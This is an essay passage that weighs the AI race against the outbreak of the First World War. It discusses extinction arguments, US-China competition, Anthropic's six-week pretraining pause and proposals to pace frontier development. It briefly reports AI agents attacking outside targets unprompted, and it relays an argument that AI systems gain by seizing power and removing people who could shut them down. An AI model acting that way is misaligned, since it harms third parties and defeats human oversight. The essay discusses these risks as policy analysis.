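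Hinsley reasoned similarly when he said that another crisis would have brought essentially the same war if Sarajevo had not. In Lebow's terms, Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is more like death, which many separate paths lead to, than like a house fire, which needs several unlucky facts to coincide. This form of argument is sound even if nobody can describe the path, but it needs evidence that most paths end in the same place.

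People have that evidence in chess, where they have seen thousands of games and know that the program is trying to win. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and its goals are the main point in dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the goals matter less than they seem to, because almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources and without people who might switch the system off. Rendall and colleagues find this worrying too, but they think none of the catastrophic scenarios is inevitable. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel calls the book's thesis "extremely incorrect" in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026). The central disagreement is about how reliably developers could give such a system goals that people can live with, and the chess comparison doesn't help settle it.

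Even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, catastrophe is not yet inevitable. They think it will follow if anyone builds superintelligence, but they leave open whether anyone will, and they want governments to agree that nobody will build it. Similarly, someone could have said on 27 June 1914 that a war between Germany and Russia would certainly be terrible without believing that it was inevitable.

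Others think superintelligence is inevitable but its date is not fixed. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project holds this view and proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040. This resembles the belief that a great war would have come sooner or later, except that the group sees enormous value in delay.

The group is better known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which American leaders keep developing AI because they expect to lose catastrophically to China if they stop. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* mocks it as speculative science fiction in which an explosion of intelligence continues "inexorably". But the scenario has two endings, one in which safety rules lead to AI that benefits people and another in which AI takes over. *AI 2027* evidently treats the result as still dependent on what people choose.

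The claim that one country is certain to win the AI race is harder to defend than the claim that the race is certain to end in catastrophe. Trump says that the United States is leading "and will continue to do so", but a lead of less than a year is weak support for that prediction. Some argue that the first country to reach superintelligence would dominate the rest. That wouldn't determine which country gets there first, and it gives the country that is behind a reason to try harder.

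### Critics of the race story

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, thinks the story of a race between the United States and China for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his argument at length. He argues that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, but the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West and don't match how people in China describe their own AI development. He adds that many people who promote the story stand to gain from investment or lighter regulation. He thinks the race to AGI that does exist is mainly between American companies.

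Rendall and colleagues, writing a year later, also find that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence. If so, the case for racing is much weaker, because that case assumes China would press on if the United States stopped. The United States could then also do more alone than most people suppose.

The claim that the AI race is locked in could be true even if some people benefit from making it. Grey had a reputation to protect when he blamed the arms race for the First World War, but the arms race was real. Ó hÉigeartaigh's point about China is stronger evidence against the claim, but it could go out of date. China might start racing because Americans keep saying they intend to dominate it. It could also find superintelligence more attractive as the technology starts to seem less like science fiction.

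*Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (Bennett School of Public Policy, Cambridge, June 2026), a collection of essays, warns that whether AI development really is a race matters less than whether the belief becomes self-fulfilling, since governments that hold it see fewer options. Verity Harding, who directs the project, accepts that countries will compete over AI but thinks that calling the competition an arms race encourages nationalism, leaves out countries such as Britain and makes cooperation harder. The war historian Lawrence Freedman adds that pressures at home can lock states into such competitions as much as real danger from abroad can.

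Belief in an inevitable war had a similar effect before 1914, when it gave Berlin and Vienna a reason to strike early. Such a belief also makes the evidence harder to interpret in hindsight. If the United States and China are racing openly in 2030, many people will conclude that those who spoke of a race in 2025 were right, even though their warnings may have started it.

The critics don't show that competition would disappear if people described it differently. American companies were racing one another for customers, investors and researchers, and would have done so even if nobody had mentioned China. Different language could make it easier for governments to reach an agreement, but they would still have to negotiate it.

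### A six-week delay

Anthropic recently carried out a small test of how much one company can do. In an essay published on 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, which gives a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had forced the decision; Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its goals and behavior match what its developers intend.

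Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project put Anthropic's delay into its model of AI progress. In the median result, dangerous capabilities arrived only two or three days later, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate.

The decision is good evidence that a company at the front of the race can choose to slow down. Anthropic had the usual reasons to carry on, and it expected the delay to put it at some disadvantage to its rivals. Anyone who says that competition leaves companies no choice has to explain this decision.

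The modeled result is weaker evidence for the power of the structure than it may seem. Anthropic delayed one training run but didn't stop its research, so its staff could keep finding ways to make the next model better. A company trying to slow the race as much as possible would not do it this way. The AI Futures Project expects a larger effect from another step Anthropic is trying, which is to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build more capable ones. The group's model suggests that applying this wait throughout the coming period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

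Amodei proposes that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. In the same model, this produces delays of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. Such a wait has more effect because it applies to every new AI model, and each one helps to build the next. The effect of one company's restraint therefore depends heavily on what the company holds back, as well as how many rivals it has.

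All these numbers are counterfactual estimates about the future, and the group calls those for the longer wait highly uncertain. They also measure only time, whereas Anthropic's stated aim was a model that is harder to steal and better aligned, which it could achieve even if dangerous capabilities arrived only two days later. Similarly, asking only how long Franz Ferdinand's survival would have delayed a war leaves out whether it would have been the same war.

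Amodei hopes for a further effect he calls a "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If other companies copied the delay, it would matter far more than the model suggests. The political scientist David Karpf doubts that much will come of this. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests cannot be aligned, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to put off selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Amodei compares outside evaluators inside AI companies to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors work only because the government can punish the banks.

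### Rivals who say they would slow down

Amodei had first called for a slower pace in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been speeding up its own development since the summer. The second was that a large group of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had attacked outside targets without being asked to, in an episode involving the company Hugging Face. The attacks did little damage, but he feared that a more capable group with similar flaws could cause a catastrophe within 6 to 12 months.

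The episode worked somewhat like a catalyst in Lebow's sense, since it changed what at least one leader wanted to do. A shock can push people toward restraint as well as toward war. The companies were still competing in September, so competition can't explain why Amodei changed course then. Levy and Vasquez ask the same question about timing when they study the outbreak of war in 1914, but here it applies to a decision to slow down.

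Goertzel says that Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the September essay, that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously, and that the White House pushed back. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that by December OpenAI also wanted to pace its work.

If these executives mean it when they say they would slow down if the others did, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game, in which everyone prefers to cooperate as long as the rest do too. They can still end up racing, because each company fears being the only one to stop. But an agreement that let them check on one another could be enough to end the race. In a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, each would do better to race whatever the others did, so they would need a penalty for racing as well.

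It is hard to tell which game this is, since people give up almost nothing by endorsing an essay. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators almost the same access as employees is useful partly because it would let rivals and governments see who was keeping a promise. He notes that some agreements between companies would face legal difficulties without the government's support.

The government has so far preferred company promises to binding rules. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

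### A hotline between Washington and Beijing

A few days earlier, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to hold regular talks about the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements, which are almost the same except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

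On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders would take the talks further at their next meeting, in Shenzhen later that month. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release and wanted to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". But Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

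A channel like this could help with one problem Lebow finds in July 1914, when governments didn't realize how far the others had changed their minds. But it would do little about the reasons for racing, so Schroeder's distinction between stopping a crisis and removing its cause applies here too. The United States and China can now warn each other when an AI system gets out of control, but neither has agreed to build such systems more slowly.

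The talks are still evidence against the strongest version of the lock-in claim, since two governments that supposedly can't cooperate on AI have begun to do so. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses, and the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. In both cases governments changed the structure, so a risk can be structural without being locked in, as long as enough of those involved can act together.

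### What carries over from 1914

Steady pressures do not fix dates or outcomes. Europe's alliances and rivalries lasted through several crises that ended peacefully. Competition between AI companies likewise makes some results more likely than others, but we can't infer from it whether a dangerous system will appear in 2027 or 2035, or what safeguards it will have.

Individuals can matter, but mostly when they hold a position that others can't easily fill. Franz Ferdinand mattered because he was heir to the throne. A researcher who leaves an AI company may be easy to replace, but a president who decides whether to regulate every American AI company is not, nor is a chief executive whose company is far enough ahead to set an example.

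Small risks add up if people keep taking them. If each new frontier model carried a 1 percent chance of a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in 50 models would be about 40 percent. Rendall and colleagues see a danger of complacency here and compare it with nuclear deterrence. They consider deterrence almost certain to fail in the long run, but governments behave as if it will work forever because there has been no nuclear war so far. AI companies could make the same mistake after a series of models that caused no serious harm.

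The comparison is closest on whether the race could itself cause a war. Rendall and colleagues cite Copeland's work on preventive war and ask whether a state might attack a rival about to build superintelligence. The attacking state's leaders would be thinking much as Moltke did about 1917. Taiwan, already a possible cause of war between the United States and China, produces a large share of the world's advanced chips.

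They also give reasons for doubt. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other's data centers over software that looks harmless. Many policymakers still dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less careful about the technology but also less likely to fight over it. Germany's generals could estimate roughly when their plan would fail by counting Russian divisions and miles of track, but nobody can count AI capabilities that way. This might mean that neither side faces a deadline like 1917, or it might lead both to misjudge who is ahead.

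### Where the comparison fails

Hindsight bias, in the strict sense, requires a known outcome. The AI race doesn't have one yet, so people who expect it to end in catastrophe don't have the same bias as historians of 1914. A related effect could still influence them, because explaining how something might happen tends to make it seem more likely. Readers should allow for this effect in any detailed scenario, whether it is *AI 2027* or an account of how AI will cure most diseases.

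The First World War is also only one case, and people who use it to think about AI have usually chosen it because it ended badly. Someone who started from the Montreal Protocol instead would be more hopeful. Neither case shows how often dangerous competitions end in disaster. Estimating that would require a list of such competitions chosen without regard to how they ended, and it isn't obvious what should be on it.

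Most importantly, starting a war differs from developing a technology. A war begins when a few governments decide to fight, and if they decide against it, the occasion may pass with little lasting effect. If Princip had missed, peace might have lasted for years. Technical progress comes from thousands of people working on related problems, and what one team fails to discover, another often finds soon afterwards. Methods also spread through publication, staff who change jobs and sometimes theft. If one AI company had never existed, its rivals would probably have built similar models within a few months or years. The streetcar argument is therefore more convincing for the arrival of a technology than for the outbreak of a war.

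The argument is much less convincing for what happens once the technology arrives. Who has it, how well they understand it and what rules they follow can all depend on particular decisions. If a model is poorly secured, a government or criminals years away from building their own can steal it.

### Why contingency is not reassuring

If the result of the AI race is still open, it could be good or bad. The murder at Sarajevo happened even though it was highly contingent. Lebow's long list of ways the archduke could have survived is also a list of precautions that failed or that nobody took. If a disaster is avoidable, effort might help prevent it, but people may not make that effort, or it may not be enough.

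Contingency also doesn't mean that people can safely wait to see what happens. In their disagreement about 1917, Lebow argues that a few more years of peace might have averted the war for good, while Levy argues that they would only have postponed it. The value of a delay in AI likewise depends on what people do with the extra time. Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now thinks that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project expects the work to take much longer, which is a reason to start sooner.

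Some forms of restraint also need long preparation. Governments can't check whether a rival is keeping an agreement until they have inspectors, methods of measurement and rules about what counts as a violation. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote in 2019 that it would be most unfortunate if people had to work out how to deliberate only once the danger was close, and they urged starting while things were fairly calm.

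Several people tried to stop the war in July 1914, but most tried only in the last week. By the time Bethmann Hollweg learned that Britain would fight, Austria-Hungary had already declared war on Serbia.
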